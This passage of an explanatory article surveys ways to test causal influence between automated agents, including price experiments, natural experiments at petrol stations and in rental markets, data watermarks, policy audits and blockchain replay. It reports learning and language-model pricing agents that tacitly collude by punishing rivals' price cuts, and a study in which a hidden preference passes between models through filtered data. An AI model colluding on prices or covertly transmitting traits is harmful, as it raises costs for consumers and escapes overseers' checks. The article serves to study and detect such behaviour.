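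Ye then made one agent undercut the other, which revealed how the pair sustained this price. The price dropped quickly and stayed low, often at the competitive level, long enough to make undercutting unprofitable. When the price reached certain "restart points", it jumped back to the original level. This pattern doesn't appear in the prices that the agents charge when left alone.

The agents hold their prices constant when demand changes, so these changes don't provide the missing excitation. When Ye gave future profits less weight, prices did vary with demand and were lower when it was high. But both agents were reacting to the same demand in the same period, so the price movement is evidence of a common cause, not of the threat.

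The agents must have tried other prices while they were learning, so a record of that phase may contain some of their responses to those prices. But their behaviour was also drifting then, which produces false links. Otherwise, an observer has to test the policies directly or wait for an accident to reveal the responses.

Accidents are more likely when agents have different information. When only one of Ye's agents could see demand, it set low prices in periods of high demand, and the other mistook this for undercutting and started price wars. Ye also describes earlier simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which agents could not perfectly observe demand or each other's behaviour. As in the economic theory of such markets, an unexpectedly low market price set off a temporary price war even if nobody had undercut. These wars leave a trace that is hard to interpret, because neither the agents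 nor an analyst with only the price series can tell whether a rival or weak demand caused the low price.

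## Deliberate tests on prices, content and policies

Someone who controls A's price can test whether it influences B's, which the price history alone can't show. In the two-shop example, suppose A's owner tosses a coin every hour and charges $1 above the usual price for heads and $1 below it for tails. The coin toss doesn't depend on the supplier's cost or on anything B did earlier. A hidden common cause may still move B's price, but it no longer moves A's, so it only adds noise to the comparison of B's prices after heads and after tails. Feedback from B to A also stops, because A doesn't react to B while the coin sets its price.

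### How many coin tosses are enough

Let r be A's price deviation under the coin, either +1 or −1. If B follows A, then

b(t) = 0.6·r(t−1) + e(t), where e(t) has variance 0.64

The owner estimates B's response by averaging b(t)·r(t−1) over n hours. The estimate is 0.6 on average, with a standard error of √(0.64/n) = 0.8/√n. A test at the 5% level reports a response when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true response must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

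0.6 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.8/√n

n = (2.8 × 0.8/0.6)² = 13.9

So 14 random price changes are enough. In the common-cost case, the expected response is zero.

A's ordinary prices vary as much as the coin does, so 14 hours of ordinary data would reveal the correlation about as easily. But with the coin, the correlation can only come from A's influence on B.

This calculation treats the noise level as known, and estimating it from the same hours raises the number to about 16. The owner can also calculate a p-value without assuming anything about the noise. If A's price has no effect on B, B would have charged the same prices after any other sequence of tosses. The p-value is the share of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences that give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one.

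The result describes B's average response to changes of $1. B might ignore smaller changes or react differently to larger ones. The test can also be run only by someone who sets A's price. A researcher could open a third shop and randomise its prices, but that would show whether B follows the third shop, not whether it follows A. People who can't set A's price have to rely on unplanned changes, such as outages.

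### Forcing a price cut

In a simulation, researchers can force a change that the agents would never make on their own, as Ye did. In an earlier experiment, from 2020, Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learning agents compete until their prices settled, generally above the competitive level. They then made one agent undercut the other for one period. The rival cut its price in the next period, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made undercutting unprofitable.

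How often agents learn to retaliate depends on the algorithm. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, repeated the exercise with a newer kind of learning agent that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. Retaliation made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of simulations.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) applies the test to language-model agents. These agents may answer the same prompt differently, so a price change after the forced cut could be chance. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, including each agent's history and random seeds, and forced a 10% cut in one copy only. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1 per unit of the cut. To check the method, they also compared two copies with no forced cut. Models that they ran on their own servers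 gave the same answer in both copies 94–98% of the time. For models reached through OpenAI's interface, the figure was only 23–45%, which makes the comparison noisier but doesn't bias it.

Any response is evidence of influence, but a small one isn't retaliation. A seller that maximizes only its current profit will also match 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's price cut in this market, because the cut makes a somewhat lower price its most profitable reply. Of nine language-model agents that set prices without being trained to, only one, based on GPT-5.2, punished the cut, with a response 1.01 times the size of the cut.

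Two trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, charged almost the same prices but had very different policies. One had trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each played against a copy of itself, both earned 96% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The version trained against the copying rival did not respond to a forced price cut, while the other matched it in full. But only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced agents that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

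### Project Nessie

A company can test real competitors in a similar way by changing its own prices. In an antitrust complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleges that Amazon began testing in the early 2010s whether other stores' pricing algorithms followed its prices, and found that many matched its increases. According to the complaint, Amazon then built a tool, code-named Project Nessie, that predicted whether the cheapest competing stores would follow a price rise on a given product. Amazon raised its price where they seemed likely to follow, and kept the higher price if they did. It risked being more expensive than a competitor until they followed, but considered this worthwhile if they followed at least 20% of the time. The FTC says that, by Amazon's own calculations, Nessie generated more than $1 billion in additional profit from 2016 to 2018.

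Amazon disputes this account. Its spokesperson Tim Doyle, quoted in Courthouse News' *Amazon artificially spiked prices and interfered with antitrust investigation, FTC claims*, said Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. He said Nessie ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended, and ended several years ago.

If the FTC is right, Amazon learned which competitors followed it without seeing any of their records. But the complaint doesn't describe a randomised test. Nessie selected products whose sellers were likely to follow, so its success rate is weak evidence about other products. Some competitors might also have raised their prices anyway, for example because a common supplier had. According to the complaint, Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Comparing prices between the on and off periods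 wouldn't reliably isolate Nessie's effect, because Amazon usually paused it for the holiday season and for Prime Day, its annual sale, when prices change for many other reasons.

In September 2024, Judge John Chun allowed the claim about Nessie to proceed, although it doesn't involve any agreement or direct communication between Amazon and its competitors. BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* (2024) describes it as the first claim under this part of the FTC Act alone that a federal court has upheld in over 40 years. BCLP is a law firm, and one of its partners led the FTC's investigation. The judge has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. A trial without a jury is due to start in Seattle on 29 March 2027, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the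 two sides disagree about whether to keep that date.

### When a test affects its own control group

Even a properly randomised test can mislead in a shared market, because treating one group can affect the other. Statisticians call this interference. Suppose a platform gives half of its kettle sellers a new pricing agent that charges $1 less, and compares their prices with those of the other half. If the other sellers' agents respond by cutting their prices by 60 cents, the two groups differ by only 40 cents. The platform would underestimate how much the new agent lowers prices and miss its influence on the other sellers, because their prices have already fallen in response.

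The platform could instead randomise whole markets, for example by changing prices for kettles but not for toasters. This works if agents in one market don't react to prices in the other, and if there are enough separate markets to compare.

A switchback design compares one market with itself at different times. The platform applies the change to the whole market during randomly chosen periods and to none of it the rest of the time. Everyone is in the same condition at any given time, so there is no separate control group that could react to the change. Choosing the periods at random also avoids the problem with Nessie's pauses, which coincided with sales and holidays.

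But reactions can carry over from one period into the next. In the two-shop example, suppose A's owner tosses the coin every six hours instead of every hour. B's price in the first hour of each block still depends on A's price in the previous block, so the estimated response is 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5. Leaving out the first hour of each block restores it to 0.6, so the owner needs to know roughly how long reactions last. Six-hour blocks also reduce the number of coin tosses from 168 a week to 28.

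In *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2021), Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu instead proposed changing every price at once, but only slightly. Suppose a platform with 1,000 sellers raises or lowers each one's price by 10 cents at random. The changes almost cancel out, and the average price typically moves by only about a third of a cent, so agents that respond to the average have almost nothing to react to. The platform can then compare sellers whose prices rose with those whose prices fell to estimate how a seller's own price affects its sales while the rest of the market stays the same. To predict the effect of raising everyone's price together, Wager and Xu combine this estimate with a model of how the market as a whole responds.

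Their method assumes that there are many participants and that each affects the others only through the market's overall state. It wouldn't work with two shops, because B sees A's change directly and no other shops cancel it out. Small changes also require more data. By the earlier formula, detecting B's response to 10-cent changes would take about 1,400 hours instead of 14.

### Planting markers in content

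On a content platform, an experimenter can randomise text instead of prices. Two agents may discuss the same news because both have read it, but neither is likely to write a particular string of 16 random characters unless it has seen that string. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) used this idea to test whether a language model had trained on particular documents.

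Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot, publishes it and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, the publisher scores all 1,000 on another system, for example by how probable the system's language model considers each one. If the published string never reached that system, directly or indirectly, the scores can't depend on which string the publisher picked. The published string is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. If r strings, including the published one, score at least as high as the published one, then

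p = r/1,000

Only the top 50 ranks give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the false-positive rate is at most 5%. This limit holds for any kind of system, without assumptions about shared news, common base models or changes in behaviour over time. When analysts shuffled the actions of learning agents, the test failed because those actions weren't interchangeable. The random strings are interchangeable because the publisher picked one at random.

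An agent that searches the web may reproduce a marker after reading it once. Reddit (2025) says in a lawsuit that it used a test post to catch the AI search company Perplexity scraping Google's search results. According to The Decoder, only Google's search engine could crawl the post, and its content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. If nobody else could read the post, the test is strong evidence that the text travelled from Google to Perplexity. It doesn't by itself show who collected the text, and Reddit is also suing three scraping companies. Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit a "show of force" in Reddit's data negotiations with Google and OpenAI.

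Detecting a marker that a model has seen only in training can require many copies of the marker. Wei and colleagues looked for hashes, which are random-looking codes that already occur in many documents, in the training data of the language model BLOOM-176B. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

Random strings are also easy to filter out. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead planted invented facts, such as the claim that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina. They compared a model's prediction error on the planted fact with its errors on 1,000 randomly generated facts. An error about 1.7 standard deviations or more below the average for the random facts was significant at the 5% level. This threshold requires the errors to be roughly normally distributed, which a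 p-value based on ranks would not.

### Hiding a marker in word choice

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, developed a marker that is harder to notice. They picked 250 pairs of fairly common words at random and used a language model to edit a set of exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They then trained other models on the edited questions and asked each to write 20,000 questions of its own. A pair "stood out" if its words appeared together noticeably more often in the model's questions than in the unedited set.

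If the model never trained on the edited questions, the planted pairs should stand out no more often than the others. Suppose there are N possible pairs, of which d are planted and K stand out. If X of the planted pairs stand out, the p-value is the probability that d pairs picked at random would include at least X of the K:

p = sum over j ≥ X of C(K, j) × C(N − K, d − j) / C(N, d)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, suppose that 5 of 20 pairs are planted, and that 6 pairs stand out, including 4 of the planted ones. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose 5 pairs. Of these, 15 × 14 = 210 include exactly 4 of the 6 pairs that stand out, and C(6, 5) = 6 include 5 of them, so p = 216/15,504 = 0.014.

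The test detected the marker at the 5% level in 58 of 60 runs across four models and three sets of questions. Two earlier methods also need only a model's output, and the better one detected its marker in 36 runs. The result was weaker when marked text made up a smaller share of the training text. At 3.3%, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models, but at 0.7% it was below 0.05 only for the two larger ones.

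Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, which is additional training of an existing model, not the much larger initial training. Their marker survived light editing in most cases, but they acknowledge that a thorough rewrite could remove it. The publisher also has to insert the marker before releasing the text, so it can't help with content that is already public.

### What a marker misses

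A marker, like a read record, can show that a text reached another system, but not that the text changed what the system did. An agent can also act on a post without repeating any of it. For example, if a false rumour about a kettle shortage leads B to raise its price, the new price won't contain any marker from the rumour.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that might refer to the preference. Another model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the filter would have removed a planted phrase. Detecting this kind of hidden influence requires randomising the preference itself, for example by training some models on numbers from the owl-loving model and others on numbers from an ordinary one, then comparing their favourite animals.

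The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models. Agents that share a base model are therefore the most likely to influence each other in this way. But they are also likely to behave alike without any influence, so observation alone is an especially unreliable way to detect influence between them.

### Asking a policy what it would do

An auditor who can query an agent's policy directly doesn't need to change anything in the market. For the two pairs of shops whose records both showed $40 every hour, the auditor only needs to run B's policy on an input in which A has just charged $30. The policy returns $40 if the shops ignore each other and $30 if B would respond to a cut.

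In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) study what an auditor could learn by asking this question for every possible situation. They consider two sellers whose policies no longer learn and depend only on the last price each seller charged. With 15 possible prices per seller, there are 225 possible pairs of last prices. The policies determine which pair follows each one, so the auditor can draw a graph with an arrow from each pair to the next. Every path eventually reaches a pair, or a cycle of pairs, that repeats forever.

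The shape of the graph can show whether sellers punish price cuts. With three possible prices, there are nine pairs of prices. If both sellers always charge the low price, every pair leads directly to that outcome. If they keep prices high by punishing cuts, most pairs lead to the low price before returning to the high one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure the largest number of paths that pass through a single pair on the way to the final prices, the number of pairs that lead to the final prices in one step, and the average path length.

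They compared these measures with the sellers' profits in 1,800 runs with Q-learning agents, using an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits.

| Measure | Correlation with the profit index, 1,800 learned pairs | Correlation in 600 runs with a second learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Most paths through a single pair | +0.67 | +0.66 |
| Pairs that lead to the final prices in one step | −0.67 | −0.41 |
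| Average path length | +0.57 | +0.55 |

An auditor can use the measures without knowing the sellers' costs, demand or past prices. But the correlations depend on which agents are in the sample. The first correlation was only +0.06 among agents that cared little about future profits, few of which kept prices high, and +0.73 among the most patient agents.

The measures also fail to detect sellers that punish a price cut by charging the low price forever (a grim trigger). No other pair of prices then leads back to the high price, so the high price is alone in its own part of the graph. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the largest part, which looks competitive. The three-price game has 101 equilibria, meaning pairs of policies in which neither seller could gain by changing its own. They classify 28 of these as competitive, but 27 of the 28 contain a grim trigger. Measuring the part of the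 graph with the highest price instead doesn't solve the problem, as it lowers the correlation for the first measure across the 101 equilibria from +0.94 to +0.02.

The learning agents almost never ended up with a grim trigger, but a programmer could easily write one. Using the shape of the graph to identify collusion would then fail, but the auditor could still detect A's influence on B from the individual answers, because B's price changes when A's does.

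Querying a policy in every situation soon becomes impractical. If the two sellers with 15 prices each remembered three periods instead of one, there would be 15⁶, or about 11.4 million, situations to check. No such list of situations exists for agents that read web pages and messages. If a policy randomises or keeps learning, one set of responses describes it only partly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose the measures as a way to decide which sellers to investigate further, not as proof of collusion. An authority would also have to verify that the policy it queried is the one the seller uses.

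## Outages and staggered adoption as natural experiments

An investigator who can't set A's price can wait for something else to set it. If A's repricing tool breaks down for a reason that has nothing to do with kettles, the breakdown serves the same purpose as random assignment in an experiment. Economists call this a natural experiment. Its weakness is that the timing wasn't actually randomised, so the investigator has to argue that it was as good as random, and the data alone can rarely settle that.

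### An outage at one shop

Suppose that whenever A's tool is down, A's page shows the list price, which is $2 above the usual level. The supplier's cost keeps changing and B's agent keeps running. The outage can then serve as an instrumental variable, like the courier fee in the feedback example. Let z be 1 during an outage and 0 otherwise:

B's response to A = (average b an hour after z = 1 − average b an hour after z = 0) ÷ (average a when z = 1 − average a when z = 0)

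The denominator is 2. If B follows A, B's price is $1.20 higher on average one hour after each outage hour, so the ratio is 0.6. In the common-cost case, B keeps responding to late cost news and its average price doesn't change. The ratio is then 0, so the outage lets us tell the two cases apart.

With a long record of normal hours for comparison, a single 12-hour outage would give the follower estimate a standard error of about 0.12. But this assumes the hours are independent, and anything else that happened to B that day would affect all twelve. Twelve one-hour outages on different days would be much better evidence.

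As with the courier fee, the outage must change A's price, be unrelated to everything else that moves B's price, and affect B's price only through A's. The price data can confirm only the first condition. The second may fail if the tool tends to crash under heavy traffic on sale days, or if both shops rent servers from the same cloud company. The third may fail if the outage also closes A's checkout. A's customers may then buy from B, and when B's stock runs low, its agent raises the price without having looked at A's.

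How the tool fails also matters. If A's page froze at its last price, A's average price over many outages would be about the same as usual, and the denominator would be close to zero. The investigator could instead compare B's prices after freezes at high and low prices. That works only if costs don't persist, because a price that froze high probably froze when costs were high.

### Subtracting an unaffected shop

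Now suppose there was only one outage, and B's courier raised its fee by 50 cents on the same day. B passes the fee on, so its price rises by $1.70 in total. Shop D uses the same courier but ignores both A and B, and its price rises by 50 cents. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

effect of the outage on B = (b during − b before) − (d during − d before) = 1.70 − 0.50 = 1.20

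Here b and d are average prices. The key assumption, known as parallel trends, is that B's and D's prices would have changed by the same amount without the outage. If the two prices moved together beforehand, that supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a shock could still hit B alone on the day of the outage. The outage must also not affect D, or interference will bias the estimate, as it can in a randomised test.

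### Events on many dates

When the same kind of event reaches many agents on different dates, an event study lines up their records by time since the event. For agent i in period t, the regression is

outcome(i, t) = usual level of i + common level of t + Σ β(k)·[i's event was k periods before t] + error

The bracket equals 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The regression leaves out k = −1, the last period before the event, and measures every other period against it. β(0), β(1) and so on show how the effect develops. The coefficients for earlier periods should be near zero, because the event hasn't happened yet. If they aren't, the agents were already following a different trend or had anticipated the event.

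When event dates are staggered, a simple version of this regression can give the wrong answer because its comparison group includes agents that have already had the event. Suppose pricing software raises a building's rent by $10 in the year of adoption and by $30 from the next year on. One building adopts in year 1 and another in year 2. Between those years, the late adopter's rent rises by $10 and the early adopter's by $20. An analyst who treats the early adopter as unaffected would conclude that the software lowered rent by $10. Comparing adopters only with buildings that haven't adopted yet or never do avoids this error.

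### The Moltbook shutdown

Moltbook, the forum for language-model agents where researchers looked for contagious hostility, had a long outage in its first week. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the outage to check a method for distinguishing agents that acted on their own from those prompted by people.

The method relies on timing. Moltbook's agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, according to Li every four hours or more. Their owners can also tell them to post at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

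CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest scored in between. The other agents, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify.

But an agent can post irregularly without human involvement. Agents decide on each visit whether to post, and one that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits would score 0.71. The four-hour schedule is also in doubt, because *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that Moltbook's instructions told agents to check in every 30 minutes.

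The scores showed no association with the content of posts or with the owners' account profiles, so Li relied on the shutdown for validation. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, until 3 February. The restart reset every agent's login token, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. (The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% above, so it's unclear how large the difference really was.)

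The order in which agents returned is weak evidence for Li's classification because the reset required a human. A scheduled agent couldn't resume until its owner logged it in again, so the order shows which owners were paying attention, and those may well be the owners who prompt their agents by hand. If the tokens had survived, the same theory would have predicted the opposite order, with scheduled agents back within one cycle and the others returning when their owners noticed. Li gives both accounts. In one place, Li says regular agents had to wait for their owners. In another, Li says they needed no reconfiguration and came back before people did, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it.

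Counting the gap as one long interval can also distort the score. An agent that posts exactly every four hours before and after the gap would score about 1.1 over the two weeks and look human-influenced. Early returners would therefore look irregular no matter who ran them, while agents that left for good or joined later would be unaffected because they have no such gap. The comparison is valid only if the calculation leaves the gap out.

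Li also compared what agents discussed before and after the shutdown. Posts hostile to humanity fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, and Li infers that people had been keeping the topic going. But all six topics that Li tracked became less common, and without an unaffected group for comparison, Li can't rule out that interest in them would have faded anyway.

The shutdown tests whether people drive the agents. It does not measure influence between agents, because they all went offline at once and none was left to react to the others' absence. The staggered returns might allow an investigator to measure this by taking pairs in which B used to reply to A and checking whether B's posts changed when A came back. But A's return date would have to be unrelated to anything else that affected B. That condition would fail if, for example, both agents' owners hurried back to promote the same cryptocurrency.

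### Pricing software at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study how profit margins changed when stations adopted pricing software, which became widely available in 2017.

They had no record of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in pricing behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list the four markers they used:

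- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of response to competitors' price changes
- the response to crude oil prices
- the response to local weather

For each marker at each station, Assad and colleagues tested every week as a possible break in behaviour and kept the one with the highest F statistic. They counted a station as an adopter if its best weeks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in summer 2017. That timing is reassuring, since chance coincidences would be unlikely to cluster just as the software arrived. But a new manager could also change several pricing habits at once. The results also depend on the choice of markers. The 2021 draft used three markers, flagged about 30% of stations and found a smaller effect.

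Stations also choose whether to adopt, and one with an ambitious manager might adopt early and raise its margins in other ways too. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument. A brand's headquarters may subsidise the software or train staff to use it, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station. With this instrument, adoption raised margins by about 15%, compared with 9% in the draft.

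The average combines markets with very different results. Stations without a local competitor saw no significant change in margins. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. When only one of two stations adopted, the draft found no change.

This difference is the best evidence in the study that the agents affected each other. The benefit of one station's software depended on whether its rival also had it, whereas software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped a station with no competitor. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. That fits agents that had learned to punish undercutting,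 as in the simulations.

The comparison would be invalid if a brand changed something else that affected margins at the same time. Shell, for example, introduced a price-matching policy in 2015. A similar policy in 2017 might have changed pricing across a whole brand, and the method would have recorded it as adoption. The market boundaries are also a weakness, because the draft counts a station as having no competitor if it is alone in its postal code, although a rival could be just across the boundary.

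The data also do not show which software each station used. Two stations with the same supplier might have raised their prices together because of a rule in the supplier's program rather than in response to each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use.

### Software that recommends rents

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied software that recommends rents to American landlords. Calder-Wang and Kim compiled adoption dates from conference surveys, press releases and social media, and matched them to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings used such software. Nearly all of these used either YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which had separate owners until YieldStar's owner, RealPage, bought LRO in 2017.

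Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters with buildings in the same area and price range that never adopted. Their event study showed no sign that the two groups' rents were diverging before adoption. The software lowered adopters' rents by about 4% in 2009, during the recession, and raised them by about 3% in 2015, during the recovery. They conclude that the software helped landlords respond faster to market conditions. Lower rents should also have raised occupancy in 2009, but the estimated increase was not statistically significant.

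Calder-Wang and Kim also used an instrument, because landlords choose whether to adopt. Management companies usually make this decision for many buildings at once, and they are more likely to adopt if the software is common in the cities where they work. The instrument therefore predicted each building's adoption from how many buildings run by other companies used the software in the manager's other cities. The estimate for 2015 hardly changed, at about 4%, but the estimated fall in 2009 grew to 16%. The methods give effects in the same direction but of different sizes. The instrument would be invalid if a manager's cities tended to boom and slump together, because adoption elsewhere would then be related to local demand.

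These results concern the software's effect on its own users. To test whether users also affected each other, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at the share of buildings in a neighbourhood that used each program. The estimates imply that as YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's buildings goes from zero to 100%, its users' rents rise by about 4% and their occupancy falls by 4 percentage points. For LRO, the figures are about 7% and 5.6 points. The share of buildings using the other program made no significant difference.

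If the software only tracked demand better, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Higher rents with more empty apartments suggest that users of one program were pricing as if they were a single landlord, but a local rise in costs could produce the same pattern. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated a model of how renters choose apartments, and used it to test whether rents were better explained by landlords maximising their profits jointly or separately. Before the 2017 merger, joint maximisation among users of the same program fitted the rents better. They found no significant evidence of joint maximisation across the two programs.

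Calder-Wang and Kim put the resulting increase at about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Their conference slides give $53, which matches the paper's hypothetical case of full coordination between the two programs after the merger. The conclusion depends on the demand model and on the instruments being unrelated to unobserved changes in landlords' costs. It also doesn't show how the coordination arose. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling landlords' data can change rents even without collusion. That distinction matters a great deal in court, but under either explanation landlords would be influencing each other through the software. A hidden rise in local costs is a greater threat to the inference of influence, because it could produce the same pattern without any.

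A more direct test would cut off one agent's view of its rivals' prices and leave everything else unchanged. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market where this nearly happened. After an antitrust settlement, one retailer lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices, and price competition weakened. They argue that lacking this data committed the retailer to its own prices, which led to higher margins. This is good evidence that the data had affected pricing, unless the lawsuit itself changed the retailers' behaviour. The rental market may soon offer a similar test, because RealPage's settlement with the US Department of Justice, proposed in November 2025, requires its software to stop using competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents.

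## Replaying the record with one agent's action changed

Experiments and outages measure how B responds to A on average. Whether A's post made B act on one particular occasion is a counterfactual question, the highest of Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. One way to answer it is to re-run the recorded episode with one action changed and let the rest of the episode respond, a method called counterfactual replay.

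Replay takes the same three steps as the earlier counterfactual calculation for the two shops: infer the noise, change one action, and recompute everything downstream. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) describe these steps for several agents in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They write each state of the environment, and each agent's observations, internal information and actions, as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Once the noise is fixed, the functions produce only one history, so changing one action produces only one alternative history.

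When agents follow known rules without randomness, there is no noise to infer. For example, if the first of the two textbook sellers on Amazon had charged $100 in one round, the second would have charged $127.06 in the next.

### Re-executing blockchain transactions

Replay works best in environments with deterministic rules, such as public blockchains, where the same transaction applied to the same state always gives the same result. Anyone with the state history can therefore re-run a block with one transaction removed or moved.

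*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025. On Uniswap, an exchange where people trade with a pool of tokens, a trader offered 0.83 ETH for a token called RATO. A front-runner bought RATO just before the trade, which pushed up the price, and sold it just after. The trader received 157.4 million RATO. The paper estimates that without the front-runner the trader would have received 167.1 million, which is what 0.83 ETH would buy at the front-runner's average price.

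A replay gives a loss higher than 9.7 million RATO, because the trader's order was about half the size of the front-runner's and would have moved the price less. The pool's rule keeps the product of its two reserves constant, apart from a 0.3% fee. Under this rule, the two recorded purchases imply that the pool held about 38.98 ETH and 8.19 billion RATO beforehand. With those reserves, the trader's order would have returned 170.3 million RATO, so the front-runner reduced the trader's purchase by 12.9 million. Calculating the front-runner's sale from the same reserves gives 1.6416 ETH, which matches the recorded amount.

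In *The Origins of MEV*, Seoev, Belousov and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of analysis to 1,050,000 blocks of the Polygon blockchain. They studied arbitrage, in which a bot profits from a price difference between pools, and looked for the earlier transaction that created each opportunity. The candidates were transactions up to 100 blocks back that had used the same pools. One of their methods replays the history to find how much the bot's transaction would have earned in a different state. If it earned $50 but would have earned $5 without a candidate, that candidate contributed $45. They traced 96.7% of the opportunities to a single transaction. When several transactions mattered, they recommend Shapley values, which average each transaction's contribution over all the orders in which the transactions could be added.

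This is good evidence about what created the opportunities, but weaker evidence about what the bots would otherwise have done. The calculation uses the same arbitrage transaction in every state. With a smaller price difference, the bot might have traded less, used another pool or done nothing, and a competitor might have acted instead. The blockchain records what each bot submitted but not the program that chose it. Replaying every later transaction unchanged therefore shows how the state would have differed if no agent had reacted to the change.

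The Uniswap example needs such a change too, since a front-runner who never bought RATO would have had none to sell. *No Place to Hide* (2026), which replays similar trades, leaves out the front-runner's sale for this reason. It also acknowledges that the trader's transaction might have changed. Some orders fix the amount to receive instead of the amount to pay, so without the front-runner, a trader using one would have paid a different amount into the pool.

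Small changes can also spread through a replay. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) replays past blocks with altered contract code that uses slightly different amounts of gas, the unit that limits how much computation a transaction may do. Some transactions that had originally run out of gas therefore succeeded in the replay, which changed the state for later transactions in the same block. The paper attributes 111 of 296 inconclusive replays to accumulated drift of this kind.

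An investigator who has a bot's program can run it on the altered state to find its reaction. Seoev and colleagues checked their results using bids from their own trading bot, which was trained on past Polygon data. A program like this could supply the missing reaction for that bot, but not for its competitors.

### When an agent samples its actions

A language model usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, so its rules alone don't determine its output. Suppose agent B acts with probability 0.7 if A's post is present and 0.4 if it is absent. On one occasion, the post was present and B acted. The probability of necessity is the chance, given both facts, that B would not have acted without the post.

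If B samples afresh in the replay, the answer is 1 − 0.4 = 0.60, regardless of what B did on the real occasion.

Suppose B draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and acts if it is below 0.7 with the post or below 0.4 without it. Since B saw the post and acted, the number was below 0.7. If the replay without the post reuses that number, B does not act only if the number was at least 0.4, which has probability 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. With a fresh draw, the probability that B does not act would be 0.6.

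Gumbel-max sampling gives the same 0.43. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, so the method picks each option with exactly its original probability. A replay keeps the same random numbers and changes only the probabilities.

We can't tell from the data which answer is right, because B never faces the same occasion both with and without the post. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived the range of answers that the data allow in *Probabilities of Causation*. Let s be the share of occasions on which B would act either way. B acts only if the post is present on a share 0.7 − s, and only if it is absent on a share 0.4 − s. No share can be negative, so s is at most 0.4. The three shares add up to 1.1 − s, which can't exceed 1, so s is at least 0.1. The probability of necessity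 is (0.7 − s)/0.7, so it lies between 0.43 and 0.86.

| Assumption about B | Share of occasions on which B would act either way | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The same draw carries over | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| B samples afresh | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| The post prevents action as often as the data allow | 0.10 | 0.86 |

In general, if B acts with probability p₁ with the post and p₀ without it, the bounds are

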